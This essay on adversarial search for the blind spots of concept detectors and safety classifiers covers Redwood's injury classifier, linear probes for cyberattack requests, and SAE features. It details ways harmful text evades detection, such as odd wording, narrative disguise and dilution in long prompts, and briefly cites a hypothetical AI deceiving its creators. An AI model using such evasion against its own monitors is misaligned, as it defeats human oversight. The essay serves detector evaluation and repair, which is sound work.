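# Finding the blind spots of concept detectors and classifiers by adversarial search

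## What a concept detector is and what it means for it to miss

A concept detector is a learned function that takes an input, usually a text or an image, and returns a score for how strongly the input shows some concept. The concept can be an injury in a story, a request for help with a cyberattack, or a dog in a photograph. Developers use detectors to filter what a language model writes and to monitor what its users ask for. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, use them to find out which concepts a model represents.

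Detectors make two kinds of error. A false positive is an input that the detector flags although the concept is absent. A miss, or false negative, is an input that shows the concept but scores below the threshold for flagging. False positives are fairly easy to find, because somebody can read through the flagged inputs. Misses are harder to find because they are among the unflagged inputs, which go unread and are usually many times more numerous. Finding them takes either a lot of random reading or an adversarial search, which is any procedure that looks for inputs the detector gets wrong instead of sampling at random.

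### Three kinds of detector

The most familiar kind of concept detector is a fine-tuned text classifier. Developers make one by taking a language model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on labelled examples until it outputs a score for the concept. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to recognise injuries in fiction. The classifier took three sentences of a story plus a proposed fourth, and scored whether the fourth introduced an injury to a character. A filter then discarded any proposed sentence that scored too high.

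A probe is a much smaller classifier, trained on the activations of another model. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) on the way to its output. Since the monitored model computes them anyway, the probe adds almost no cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that screen requests to one of Google's language models for cyberattacks. The simplest of them is linear. If xⱼ is the activation vector at token j of a text with n tokens, and w is a vector of learned weights, the probe computes

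score = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b ),

where b is a learned constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. So each token gets a number and the probe averages the numbers.

The third kind is a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many. The largest SAEs examined in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) have about a million features each. Researchers label a feature only after training, by looking at the texts on which it is active. If these are all harmful requests, for example, they give it that label. People then tend to treat the feature as a detector of harmful requests with a threshold of zero, so that any activation counts as a detection. However, active examples show what a feature does "but not what it fails to do", as Tian and colleagues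 put it. Because the label was attached afterwards, a feature that is inactive on a harmful request may be unreliable, or its label may be broader than what it tracks.

### Threshold, precision and recall

A score becomes a decision when someone picks a threshold and flags everything above it. The definition of a flag varies. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, counts a message as flagged only if the service recommends some action, such as blocking it or sending it to a moderator. A harmful message that the service only records therefore counts as a miss.

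Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 texts, of which 200 are harmful. The detector flags 180, and 160 of those really are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,780 | 9,820 |
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that show the concept (160 of 180, or 89%). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of texts showing the concept that the detector flags (160 of 200, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags (20 of 9,800, or about 0.2%).

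Precision is the easiest of these numbers to measure, because it requires labeling only the 180 flagged texts. Recall also requires the 200 in the bottom row, which an evaluator doesn't know in practice. The 40 misses are among 9,820 unflagged texts, so someone labeling unflagged texts at random would have to label about 245 for each miss they found.

Lawyers who use software to sort documents for litigation have the same problem, and some measure it with an elusion test. As the law firm Hunton describes it, reviewers read a random sample of the documents that the software classed as irrelevant. The share that turn out to be relevant is the elusion rate. Here it would be 40 in 9,820, or 0.4%, even though the detector misses a fifth of the harmful texts. A detector that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of only 2%. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, a trade body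 for this kind of legal work, prefers elusion tests partly because sampling for recall takes so much work when relevant documents are rare. That is a fair practical reason, but an evaluator who wants to examine the misses themselves still has to label about 245 unflagged texts, on average, to find each one.

Now suppose the evaluator reads the 50 highest-scoring texts and finds that all 50 are harmful. In information retrieval, the share of the top k results that are relevant is called precision at k, so here precision at 50 is 100%. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a section of a 2008 textbook, lists as the measure's advantage that it needs no estimate of how many relevant documents exist. For the same reason, it doesn't show how many harmful texts the detector missed. The detector in the example could have missed 150 harmful texts instead of 40, or none, and the top 50 could have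 been the same texts with the same scores. Even an evaluator who knew that there were 200 harmful texts could conclude only that recall is between 25% and 100%. This matters for activation maximisation, which examines the top of the ranking by finding or constructing the inputs on which a detector scores highest.

A weakness of precision is that it changes with how common the concept is. If recall stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 0.2%, but only 20 of the 10,000 texts are harmful, the detector flags 16 harmful texts and about 20 harmless ones. Precision drops from 89% to 44%, although the detector has not changed. *SITO* accounts for this by recomputing precision for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful.

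### What it costs to move the threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. *CT0* (2026) measures this tradeoff for one fast screening model on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, all in adversarial wording. At a threshold of 0.3, the model caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. At 0.2, it caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%. At these rates, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 for the 10,000 texts above would catch 13 more of the 200 harmful texts and add about 930 false alarms. Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, since the 210 harmless requests were deliberately hard cases.

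How many false alarms to accept in exchange for fewer misses depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Ziegler and colleagues chose an extreme threshold, flagging anything that scored above roughly 0.002. Their baseline classifier then missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. That is acceptable for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but a company can't turn away a quarter of its users. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

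Some misses are accepted by whoever sets the threshold. They score just below it, and lowering it slightly would catch them. Other misses score close to zero, and no usable threshold would catch them. These are more worrying, and an evaluator can't find them by reading the borderline cases.

### Scattered errors and blind spots

If the 40 misses are spread evenly, so that the detector misses about one in five harmful texts of every kind, there isn't much to repair except the detector's general quality. Suppose instead that 50 of the 200 harmful texts are fiction, and that the detector catches 10 of those 50 and all of the other 150. Overall recall is still 80%, but recall on fiction is only 20%.

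A blind spot is a kind of input on which the detector misses systematically. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, define it formally as a coherent subset of the data on which the model does much worse than on the rest by some measure such as recall. A subset is coherent if a human-understandable concept unites its members. Without this requirement, any random handful of errors would qualify, because the model's error rate on it would be 100%.

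Their paper also warns that search results can easily mislead. If a classifier is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people, but a search method returns only the other 10%, the classifier can seem to fail on all such pictures. An evaluator who has found several misses of one kind therefore needs fresh examples of that kind, including ones the classifier gets right, before calling it a blind spot.

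An average can hide large differences in recall between kinds of input. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports an overall recall of 94.77% for a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material a language model will read. Recall was 99.88% on synthetic attacks and 86.20% on original malicious records, so the overall figure depended mostly on how many of each the test set contained. A gap that large is a reason to look closer, but it isn't yet a blind spot in the strict sense, since where a record came from is hardly a concept. Kramár and colleagues have a clearer case. At one fixed threshold, their linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, because averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens dilutes the signal from a few harmful sentences.

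Blind spots can also come from the training data. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give the example of a classifier trained on black dogs and on white or brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly in this data, so the classifier may learn to use colour and then confidently label every white dog a cat. Errors with a cause like this cluster together, so finding one misclassified white dog helps a search find others. SAE features also have their own mechanism for misses, called absorption. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at once, and a general feature such as "math" can fail to activate whenever a more specific one such as "algebra" is active.

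### Where a search may look, and who decides

For years most research on adversarial inputs studied small perturbations. The researcher starts from an image that the model classifies correctly and changes the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, and the model's answer flips. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that this game had little to do with real attackers, and set out five degrees of freedom that an attacker might have:

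- an indistinguishable change to a given input
- any change to a given input that preserves its content
- any input that looks real to a person
- any input that carries the required content
- any input whatsoever

The search for misses belongs at the fourth degree, where the text can be anything that shows the concept. Small perturbations produce only inputs close to those the evaluator already has. For example, no imperceptible change turns a picture of a black dog into a picture of a white one.

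Small changes to an image's pixels don't change its correct label. If the original picture shows a dog, so does the altered copy. An unrestricted search can't rely on an original image for the label. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image of a bird or a bicycle, so human judges had to look at every submission. An attack counted only if the judges agreed unanimously on what the image showed and the model confidently chose the other label.

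Every search of this kind needs a judge, which is a person or model that decides whether an input shows the concept. The evaluator takes the judge's decisions as the truth, so the judge has to be independent of the detector. If the detector's own score were used instead, the 40 misses in the example would count as harmless texts and recall would be 100%. The same failure occurs less obviously when a judge model was trained on the same labels as the detector and has the same blind spot.

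The search is another reason to check that a text still contains the concept. The easiest way to lower a text's injury score is to remove the injury, and a search that rewards only low scores will drift towards doing that. Ziegler and colleagues accepted a text from their hired writers only if it scored low and the writer believed it described an injury. In the final round, two other people checked each text, and a third broke ties. Kramár and colleagues had a language model disguise harmful requests as narratives, and used a second model to confirm that the reply to each disguised request was still harmful.

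Judges also make mistakes, and when misses are rare, false reports can outnumber real ones. If a judge reads all 9,820 unflagged texts, recognises all 40 misses, and wrongly calls 1% of the harmless texts harmful, the evaluator gets about 138 reported misses, of which about 98 are false.

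## The 2021 dispute over searching for a "violence" direction

Buck Shlegeris described Redwood's injury classifier in *Redwood Research's current project*, posted on 21 September 2021, about seven weeks after the work began. Redwood wanted a language model that continues pieces of fiction without ever describing someone getting injured. It also wanted the filtered model's continuations to be almost as good as the original model's, so that people comparing the two would prefer the filtered one about half the time.

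Redwood built the filter first. Filtering is slow because the language model has to try again whenever the classifier rejects a continuation, so Redwood planned to then train a single model to imitate the filtered process, probably with the classifier's score as the reward. For training data, contractors labelled machine-written continuations of fan fiction. Redwood used rules of thumb to pick opening snippets that were likely to turn violent. Random snippets would have wasted most of the labels, because Shlegeris estimated that less than 1% of them were at all likely to continue with an injury.

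Redwood started the project because of an analogy with future AI systems. Such a system might be capable of something it must never do, such as deceiving its creators, and the only trustworthy check might be slow, such as a person thinking carefully about each output. Its developers would then want a fast classifier that could reject some safe outputs but must never accept a dangerous one. Shlegeris wasn't sure how seriously to take "never", and thought the goal might be reliability so high that Redwood would have to do something new to achieve it.

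### What the classifier missed

By 20 September Redwood had a list of the worst continuations that its favourite classifier accepted. In one example, the narrator runs across a room with a baby while a friend calls out a warning, and the continuation is "I dropped my baby as I ran." In another, the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the continuation is "It had the effect that you'd expect." In the one that seemed worst to Shlegeris, a character charges at another with a knife, and the knife "collided with" the other's back.

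These are different kinds of mistake. Nobody attacks the baby, so the text contains an injury without any violence. The gunshot is violent, but the continuation never mentions a wound, so the reader has to infer one. The knife attack is a very ordinary kind of fictional violence, and only the verb is strange.

Redwood didn't count every miss as an egregious failure. In another snippet, which some of its classifiers accepted, several priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the continuation clumsily suggests that some of them succeeded. Shlegeris gave the text to several language models to continue, and the smaller ones, including one that Redwood had fine-tuned on fan fiction, carried on as if nothing bad had happened to Fil. Only the largest version of GPT-3 got it right. He concluded that the generator hadn't understood that anyone was hurt. He didn't consider the miss egregious,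 since one justification for the project was to prevent harm that an AI system causes intentionally. The gunshot snippet did count, because the generator continued that story in a way that implied an injury.

This exclusion is hard to accept for someone repairing a detector, because a reader still encounters an injury in the story, whether or not the model understood it. Shlegeris also had doubts. He thought it might be better to train a classifier that becomes cautious whenever it doesn't understand a text, and he didn't know how often the generator's continuations should have to imply harm before one concludes that the generator understood the text.

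Because of this exclusion, a miss counts only when the information that someone got hurt is somewhere inside the generator. An evaluator could try to find that information and use it to search for misses.

### The proposal and the reply

That is roughly what a commenter under the post suggested. A direction in a language model's activation space can correspond to a concept. If one corresponds to violence, moving a text's representation along it makes the text more or less violent. The commenter called this a "violence latent", meaning any internal variable that tracks violence and that a researcher can set. "Latent" later also became a name for the features of sparse autoencoders.

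The commenter proposed finding the violence latent, holding it constant, and generating text from an evenly spaced grid of points around it. The resulting texts should all be violent but differ widely in style and content. People would then label those that the classifier accepted. In a variant, the researcher encodes texts already known to be violent and generates others near each one, keeping the violence latent fixed. The commenter also asked about guided generation, in which a second model steers the generator's choice of words, here towards violent continuations.

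Shlegeris replied that Redwood had tried similar but less sophisticated things. His main worry was that fine-tuning a classifier already amounts to finding a violence latent. If so, the search would use the same notion of violence as the classifier and wouldn't find new mistakes. The mistakes that are hardest to get rid of would be the ones it couldn't find. He had the same worry about guided generation.

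Some simple geometry helps to see what they disagreed about. Let z be the list of numbers that represents a text, v the direction for violence, and w the direction along which the classifier scores texts, with v and w both of length 1. (Real classifiers aren't this simple.) If θ is the angle between v and w, then w = v cos θ + u sin θ, where u is some direction perpendicular to v. The commenter's search fixes v·z at a high value a and varies everything else, so the classifier's score is

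w·z = a cos θ + (u·z) sin θ.

If fine-tuning has found exactly the violence latent, θ is 0 and every generated text scores a, so the classifier flags all of them and the search finds nothing. If θ is about 37°, the score is roughly 0.8a + 0.6(u·z). With a = 3 and a threshold of 1, the classifier then misses every text for which u·z is below about −2.3, even though these texts are as violent as the rest. The search can therefore work if the classifier and the latent differ enough, and Shlegeris in effect expected that they wouldn't.

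His next reply raised a separate objection that doesn't depend on θ. Redwood's classifier was supposed to recognise that an injury occurred or got worse, which isn't the same as recognising violence. He suspected that snippets which activate an injury latent are particularly easy cases, and that most of the problem lies in injurious text that doesn't activate it. His example was the dropped baby, which the model probably didn't represent as an injury, so he wouldn't have expected a search for text that maximises the latent to find it. In the geometry above, these are harmful texts with low v·z, so a search that holds v·z high never reaches them.

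This is a good objection to activation maximisation, but it applies less well to the commenter's proposal, which was to hold the latent at a fixed level while varying the rest of the text. In the knife attack, a character charges at someone with a knife and the knife hits, so a violence latent would very plausibly be active, and the classifier seems to have missed it because of the odd wording. Sampling violent text in many styles is a sensible way to find a miss like that, but a much less sensible way to find one like the dropped babies. Redwood's short list of bad misses included both kinds.

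### Twenty concepts of violence

Shlegeris also conjectured that the misses were so hard to eliminate because the model might have something like 20 different concepts for violence, and fine-tuning has to find each of them. He gave no evidence for this, and the number was clearly a rough guess. But it would explain how a classifier can be very reliable at detecting stabbings and very bad at detecting dropped babies. It also implies that the classifier's errors are concentrated in blind spots rather than scattered.

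The conjecture's implications for the commenter's proposal are less clear. Suppose the classifier has found 17 of the 20 concepts. Searching along one of those 17 will mostly return text that the classifier already flags. Searching along one of the other three would return misses almost every time, which is better than anything Redwood had. But somebody would first have to find those three in the model and recognise them as kinds of injury, and if Redwood had known what they were, it could have collected training examples of them directly.

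### The case for a poor latent

The commenter's best argument was that even a poor latent is probably a better starting point than random sampling, which has rapidly diminishing returns as misses become rare. An example with invented numbers shows that this argument is stronger than it may look.

Suppose 1 in 100 random continuations is injurious and the classifier misses 1% of those. Among 10,000 continuations, 100 are injurious and the classifier misses one. People only need to read the texts the classifier accepts. If there are no false alarms, these are the one it missed and 9,900 harmless texts.

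Now suppose that a crude latent produces text that is injurious 90% of the time, but so obviously that the classifier misses only 0.01% of the injurious texts. Of 10,000 texts, 9,000 are injurious, and the classifier misses 0.9 of them on average. People read those misses and the 1,000 harmless texts, so they find one miss for every 1,100 texts they read instead of every 9,900. The search is about nine times as efficient, even though the classifier is a hundred times less likely to miss each injurious text. This works because the classifier removes the easy cases without anyone having to read them, and because generating texts takes little effort compared with labelling them, as Shlegeris assumed in the post.

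So the objection that these are mostly easy cases isn't enough to reject the proposal. But Redwood was already choosing snippets likely to turn violent, so random sampling is the wrong baseline and the real gain would be smaller. The calculation also doesn't distinguish between kinds of misses. Such a search finds misses only where the latent is active, so an evaluator could find hundreds of strangely worded descriptions of stabbings and still not know that the classifier accepts passages where a baby is dropped.

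The commenter also argued that failing to find a violence latent, or finding one that was clearly too narrow, would be informative. Violence is very common in fiction and news, so a generative model that hasn't learned it as a concept is probably too stupid to be a useful stand-in for the systems that Redwood was worried about, and a classifier based on it probably wouldn't be good either. This seems right about a model with no concept of violence. But if Shlegeris's conjecture is true, a model might understand violence well and still have 20 partial latents for it instead of a single one that a researcher could find. A narrow latent is more useful to an evaluator than no latent, because the kinds of injury it leaves out are an obvious place to look for blind spots.

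Neither of them supported these claims with an experiment. The evidence on whether text can match a concept without activating its latent came later, from work on sparse autoencoders.

### The no-free-lunch argument

Shlegeris's worry that fine-tuning has already found the latent resembles a more general argument in his post. He described it as a kind of no-free-lunch theorem, though he argued for it informally, and he admitted that it had tripped him up repeatedly. It goes like this:

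1. An evaluator has a huge number of unlabelled texts that the classifier accepts, and can afford human labels for only a few.
2. The evaluator finds some signal that picks out texts on which the classifier is unusually likely to be wrong.
3. Whoever runs the classifier can compute the same signal for every new text, before deciding whether to accept it.
4. They can therefore add the signal to the classifier, which will then reject more of these texts and miss less.
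5. Once the classifier makes full use of the signal, the signal no longer helps anyone to find misses.

Let s be the classifier's score and r the new signal. The signal helps the evaluator only if P(injury | s, r) differs from P(injury | s). In that case, P(injury | s, r) is a better score than s, and the developer should use it.

One of Shlegeris's examples is a second model, which an evaluator could use to look for texts that it labels dangerous and the classifier labels safe. This would probably find misses with less effort, but if the second model detects something that the classifier doesn't, the developer could also combine the two and get the benefit at deployment.

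His other example is less obvious. Suppose the classifier rejects 99 continuations of a story and accepts the 100th. The accepted one is suspect. Assume that the classifier misses 1% of injurious continuations and wrongly rejects 10% of harmless ones. For an ordinary prompt, where 1% of continuations are injurious, about one in 8,900 accepted continuations contains an injury. For a prompt where 99% are injurious, 52% of accepted continuations do. An evaluator would therefore benefit from reading continuations that the classifier accepted after a long run of rejections. But the filter can also count rejections and become stricter as they add up.

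The same reasoning applies to the violence latent. If its value predicts which accepted texts are injurious, the developer can feed that value to the classifier. This helps someone who wants to repair the detector, because step 4 is a repair. But the argument rules out a signal that keeps revealing misses after the classifier has learned all the information in it.

### Where the argument fails

The weak point is step 3, which assumes that whatever is available to the evaluator is also available at deployment. Often it isn't.

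Human judgement is the clearest exception. Anyone who reads the sentence about the baby can see that the classifier got it wrong, but people are too slow to check every continuation, which was the reason for training a classifier. People also have hunches about what sort of sentence would fool a classifier, and nobody knows how to turn these into a program. Redwood later paid writers to act on such hunches.

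An evaluator can also know how a text was produced. If someone paraphrases a passage that people have already labelled as injurious, the result is probably injurious too. The classifier has no access to this history when it scores the new text. According to Shlegeris, Redwood had made initial attempts at two searches of this kind. One looked for prompts after which the classifier would accept a continuation in which somebody gets stabbed in the face. The other used GPT-3 to paraphrase snippets that the classifier had got wrong. In both, the evaluator put the injury in the text. The no-free-lunch argument is about choosing texts from an unlabelled pool, so it doesn't cover texts that come with a label.

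Under this distinction, the argument applies to the commenter's proposal to pick texts for labelling by the latent's value. It doesn't apply to generating neighbours of texts known to be violent, because the evaluator then starts with information that the classifier lacks.

However, how a text was produced doesn't guarantee that it counts as violent, so a judge still has to check the results. Even a stabbing in the face may not count, because a search over prompts could find a prompt in which the victim is a robot, and Redwood's rules excluded damage to robots and skeletons.

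The last exception concerns methods that need too much computation to deploy. An evaluator can run ten large models on a sample of texts once, while a developer may be unable to run them on every text indefinitely. In the test with Fil, for example, generating several continuations and checking whether they imply an injury could reveal misses, but doing this for each proposed sentence would make a slow filter much slower. Shlegeris accepted that such methods are still helpful and important, and that deploying an ensemble of models wouldn't be competitive. But he argued that the core of the problem is probably solved once all that remains is to distil the ensemble, meaning to train a single model that needs little computation to reproduce its verdicts. That may be true of his long-term problem, but an evaluator repairing a particular detector still has to do the distilling, and until then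 the methods that need more computation will keep revealing misses.

### Labelling just above the threshold

Shlegeris said that labelling texts the classifier only just accepts "definitely works" as a way to find misses. In his example, the score is the probability that a text is safe, and the classifier accepts anything above 99%. Texts below 99% aren't worth labelling because the classifier already rejects them. Texts at 99.1% are more likely to be misses than texts at 99.9%.

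The reasoning assumes that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. About nine of every 1,000 texts that a calibrated classifier scores at 99.1% are injurious, compared with about one of every 1,000 at 99.9%. Labeling texts at 99.1% therefore finds about nine times as many misses as labeling the same number at 99.9%. Redwood's own classifier was "extremely uncalibrated", so the factor of nine wouldn't apply to it. The advice still holds as long as injurious texts become rarer as the safety score rises.

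A reader objected that Redwood should label texts that the classifier scores at 50%, because it would learn the most from them. The label of a text at 50% carries one bit of information, while the label of a text at 99.1% carries about 0.07 bits. The reader also pointed out that the uncertainty is in the classifier, not in the text. Either someone gets hurt in a text or nobody does, so a text that scores near the threshold is not special.

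Another reader replied that the aim is to make fewer errors at the threshold, and that information is only a means to this. Lowering an injurious text's score from 50% to 0% corrects no error, since the classifier rejects the text either way, but lowering it from 99.1% to 98.9% turns a miss into a correct rejection. The objector answered that labels for texts at 50% also help the classifier recognise safe texts, and that learning to tell injurious texts from safe ones in general matters more than any single correction.

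A third reader suggested a toy model in which retraining on a text shifts its score by only a small amount. Under that assumption, only texts very close to the threshold can cross it, so those are the ones that should be labeled. The toy model leaves out that, in practice, one label also affects the scores of many other texts, by amounts that are hard to predict.

The question therefore remained unresolved for training, where the answer depends on how well the classifier generalises from each label. The objection doesn't apply to finding misses, because a text scored at 50% can't be a miss when the threshold is 99%.

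A more serious limitation of labelling near the threshold is that most misses may be elsewhere. Suppose that 1,000 texts score around 99.1% and 100,000 score around 99.9%. If the classifier is calibrated, the first group contains about nine misses and the second about 100. Misses in the first group take fewer labels to find, but an evaluator who stops there will see only a small share of the misses, and a slightly stricter threshold would have caught those anyway.

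Redwood had put a version of the filter online, with a threshold of 10% on the estimated chance of injury, and readers of the post soon found misses that scored far below it. One reader wrote about a tyrant who threatens to mulch anyone who resists. Many people resist, and she prepares her mulching machine. The sentence "Her workers did the rest" scored 0.15%. Even with a calibrated classifier, an evaluator would have to read about 670 texts with that score to find one injury.

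## What search for the strongest activation returns

Interpretability researchers use activation maximisation to work out what a feature or a neuron (a single number in a model's activations) responds to. They look for the most strongly activating inputs in two ways.

The more common way to find a feature's strongest activations is to rank a dataset. Researchers run the model on a large collection of texts, sort the texts by activation, and read the top ten or twenty. One run records every feature, so the method takes little compute per feature when they study thousands. But a ranking can only return texts in the collection. If most of the violence in it comes from crime reports, the top of the list will be crime reports, and a reader can't tell whether the feature tracks violence or crime reporting.

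The alternative is to construct an input by optimisation, which researchers call feature visualisation. For an image model, they start from random pixels, compute how changing each pixel would affect the activation, adjust all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeat. The result doesn't depend on what a dataset contains. It can also separate concepts that usually occur together, for example by showing violence without news reporting.

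### Why text is harder to optimise than images

Text can only change by whole tokens, whereas a pixel can become slightly brighter. For example, no token lies a tenth of the way from "knife" to "spoon". Trying every possible text is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different texts of ten tokens.

A method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) gets around this with an approximation. It writes each token as a vector with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The activation then has a gradient with respect to every entry, including the zeros. If g(i, b) is the gradient for token b at position i, replacing token a with token b should change the activation by about

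g(i, b) − g(i, a).

One backward pass through the model therefore gives an estimate for every possible replacement. GCG picks a random position, samples replacements with good estimates, runs the model on each resulting text, and keeps the best one.

But a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, February 2026) measures how much this matters on 50 features. Among the swaps GCG tried that raised the activation, those with the best gradient estimates were hardly more common than those with mediocre ones. However, the best-ranked swaps accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the estimates are noisy but sometimes lead to very good swaps.

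GCG also gets stuck in local optima. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same starting text, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation in the dataset. In 62% of comparisons, starting from text the model had generated worked better than starting from random tokens.

### How ADAPT works

ADAPT combines GCG with beam search, a procedure that extends several candidate texts at once and keeps only the best at each step. It has three parts:

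1. *Initialisation.* ADAPT starts from single tokens and lengthens them with tokens that the language model considers likely. It does this in three separate groups, so that one promising text doesn't crowd out the others. Some new tokens go into the middle of the text, because the activation is measured at the last token. If a feature is active only on one particular word, a search that can only append will tend to repeat that word instead of improving what comes before it.
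2. *Mutation.* Over 25 rounds, ADAPT replaces tokens in the surviving texts. In each round it chooses at random between GCG's gradient estimates and the language model's own predictions.
3. *Selection.* Each group always keeps its best texts, and the groups compete for the remaining places. A penalty on unnatural text grows in later rounds.

Cardoso and colleagues tested it on 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They chose features that varied in how often they are active, how many different tokens activate them, and whether the activation is concentrated on one token or spread over a passage. Activation scales differ between features, so they divided each constructed text's activation by that of the top dataset example. A ratio above 1 means that the constructed text activated the feature more strongly than the top dataset example did.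 They also recorded where the text would rank among the top 15 dataset examples.

ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features. It beat EPO, a variant of GCG that balances activation against natural wording, on 78.6%, and a plain beam search called BEAST on 84.0%. GCG did better than BEAST in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, which helps explain why combining them works. ADAPT had or tied for the highest average ratio in every layer tested.

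It is now feasible to construct text that strongly activates a feature, but the result is not guaranteed to be the true maximum. If ADAPT finds only weakly activating text for a feature, text that activates it more strongly may still exist.

### What the constructed texts look like

The texts GCG finds are mostly gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words. To discourage gibberish, one can maximise f(x) − λH(x), where f(x) is the activation on a text x, H(x) measures how unlikely the text is under a language model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When Cardoso and colleagues added such a penalty to GCG, larger values of λ reduced the activations, and human raters didn't find the texts significantly easier to interpret.

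Three people, including one of the researchers, rated texts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that closely matches the top dataset examples). ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than GCG's with or without the penalty. For GCG's texts, ratings correlated with activation at 0.645. But a text that showed the feature's pattern in a different language or domain could only get a 4. The ratings therefore show that optimisation can recover what a ranked dataset already shows, but provide little evidence about whether it finds anything the dataset lacks.

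For a detector of harmful text, natural wording also matters because a judge has to decide whether the text shows the concept. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) shows how a search can meet its objective without producing anything to judge. In one task, the search had to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that a language model would call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. That search targeted a word rather than a feature, but a search for high activations can take the same kind of shortcut. Graham and colleagues therefore compare methods by the strongest text each one finds within a range of surprise typical of human writing.

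### Why the search can't return misses

An evaluator who maximises the detector's own score can find false alarms but not misses, because every text worth returning scores above the threshold. If one of the highest-scoring texts for a "violence" feature is a recipe for pulled pork, the feature has a problem that raising the threshold won't fix. Several such texts may show that the label is wrong and the feature tracks something else, such as tearing things apart.

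*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example of what gets overlooked. It uses six images: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat, and a researcher considers four possible labels for it.

| Label | Active images that show the concept (precision) | Images showing the concept that are active (recall) | Overlap |
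| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Overlap is the number of images that both activate the neuron and show the concept, divided by the number that do either or both. This neuron misses half of the animals, but a researcher who looks only at the images that activate it will rate "animal" as highly as "pet", because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo never appear in the ranking.

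(The paper calls the first column "recall" and the second "precision". It treats the label as a prediction of when the neuron is active, whereas an evaluator treats the neuron as a prediction of when the concept is present, and this swaps the two.)

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring explanations. In two tests, they altered the concept labels drastically, for example by deleting half of them at random, and checked whether the score dropped. Only five measures passed both tests, including overlap and the ordinary correlation coefficient. Scoring explanations on only the most activating inputs failed, although it may be the most common way to evaluate explanations of neurons.

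### Searching for the lowest activation instead

Minimising the score doesn't find misses either, because the search drifts towards text without the concept. With an SAE feature, no single text has the lowest activation, because it is exactly zero on nearly all text.

Many vision networks compute a number for each feature and then replace negative values with zero. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) examined the images that produce the most negative values before this replacement. In the first layer of one network, these were roughly the most activating images with their colours reversed. In later layers, where features correspond to things like objects, they bore no visible relation to the feature. People could learn to predict the most negative images from the most activating ones for features in the first layer, but not in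 later layers.

Hamblin and colleagues therefore searched for something else. They split a feature's activation into contributions from the layer before it:

f(x) ≈ E⁺(x) − E⁻(x),

where E⁺ adds up everything that raises the activation and E⁻ everything that lowers it. A "maximally tense" image has large values of both. The team picked examples in which the two nearly cancel and leave the feature just inactive. Their illustration is a duck's bill, which looks somewhat like a banana, so a banana feature needs something to keep it from activating.

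This comes much closer to a search for misses, because it looks for inputs that contain strong evidence for the concept but leave the feature inactive. A judge would have to separate misses, such as a banana in some inhibiting setting, from correct rejections, such as a duck's bill. Hamblin and colleagues wanted to understand inhibition and didn't count misses. They also warn that both terms can be large merely because the network stores unrelated features in overlapping directions.

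### The interpretability illusion

Top examples can mislead even as a guide to what a feature responds to. The best-known demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues), from April 2021, five months before Redwood's post. It ranked 624,712 sentences from four datasets by how strongly they activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described people pulling documents and business cards out of pockets and briefcases.

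Annotators then looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 groups of random sentences. But they also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions in BERT's activation space, though there is no known reason for these directions to be meaningful. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

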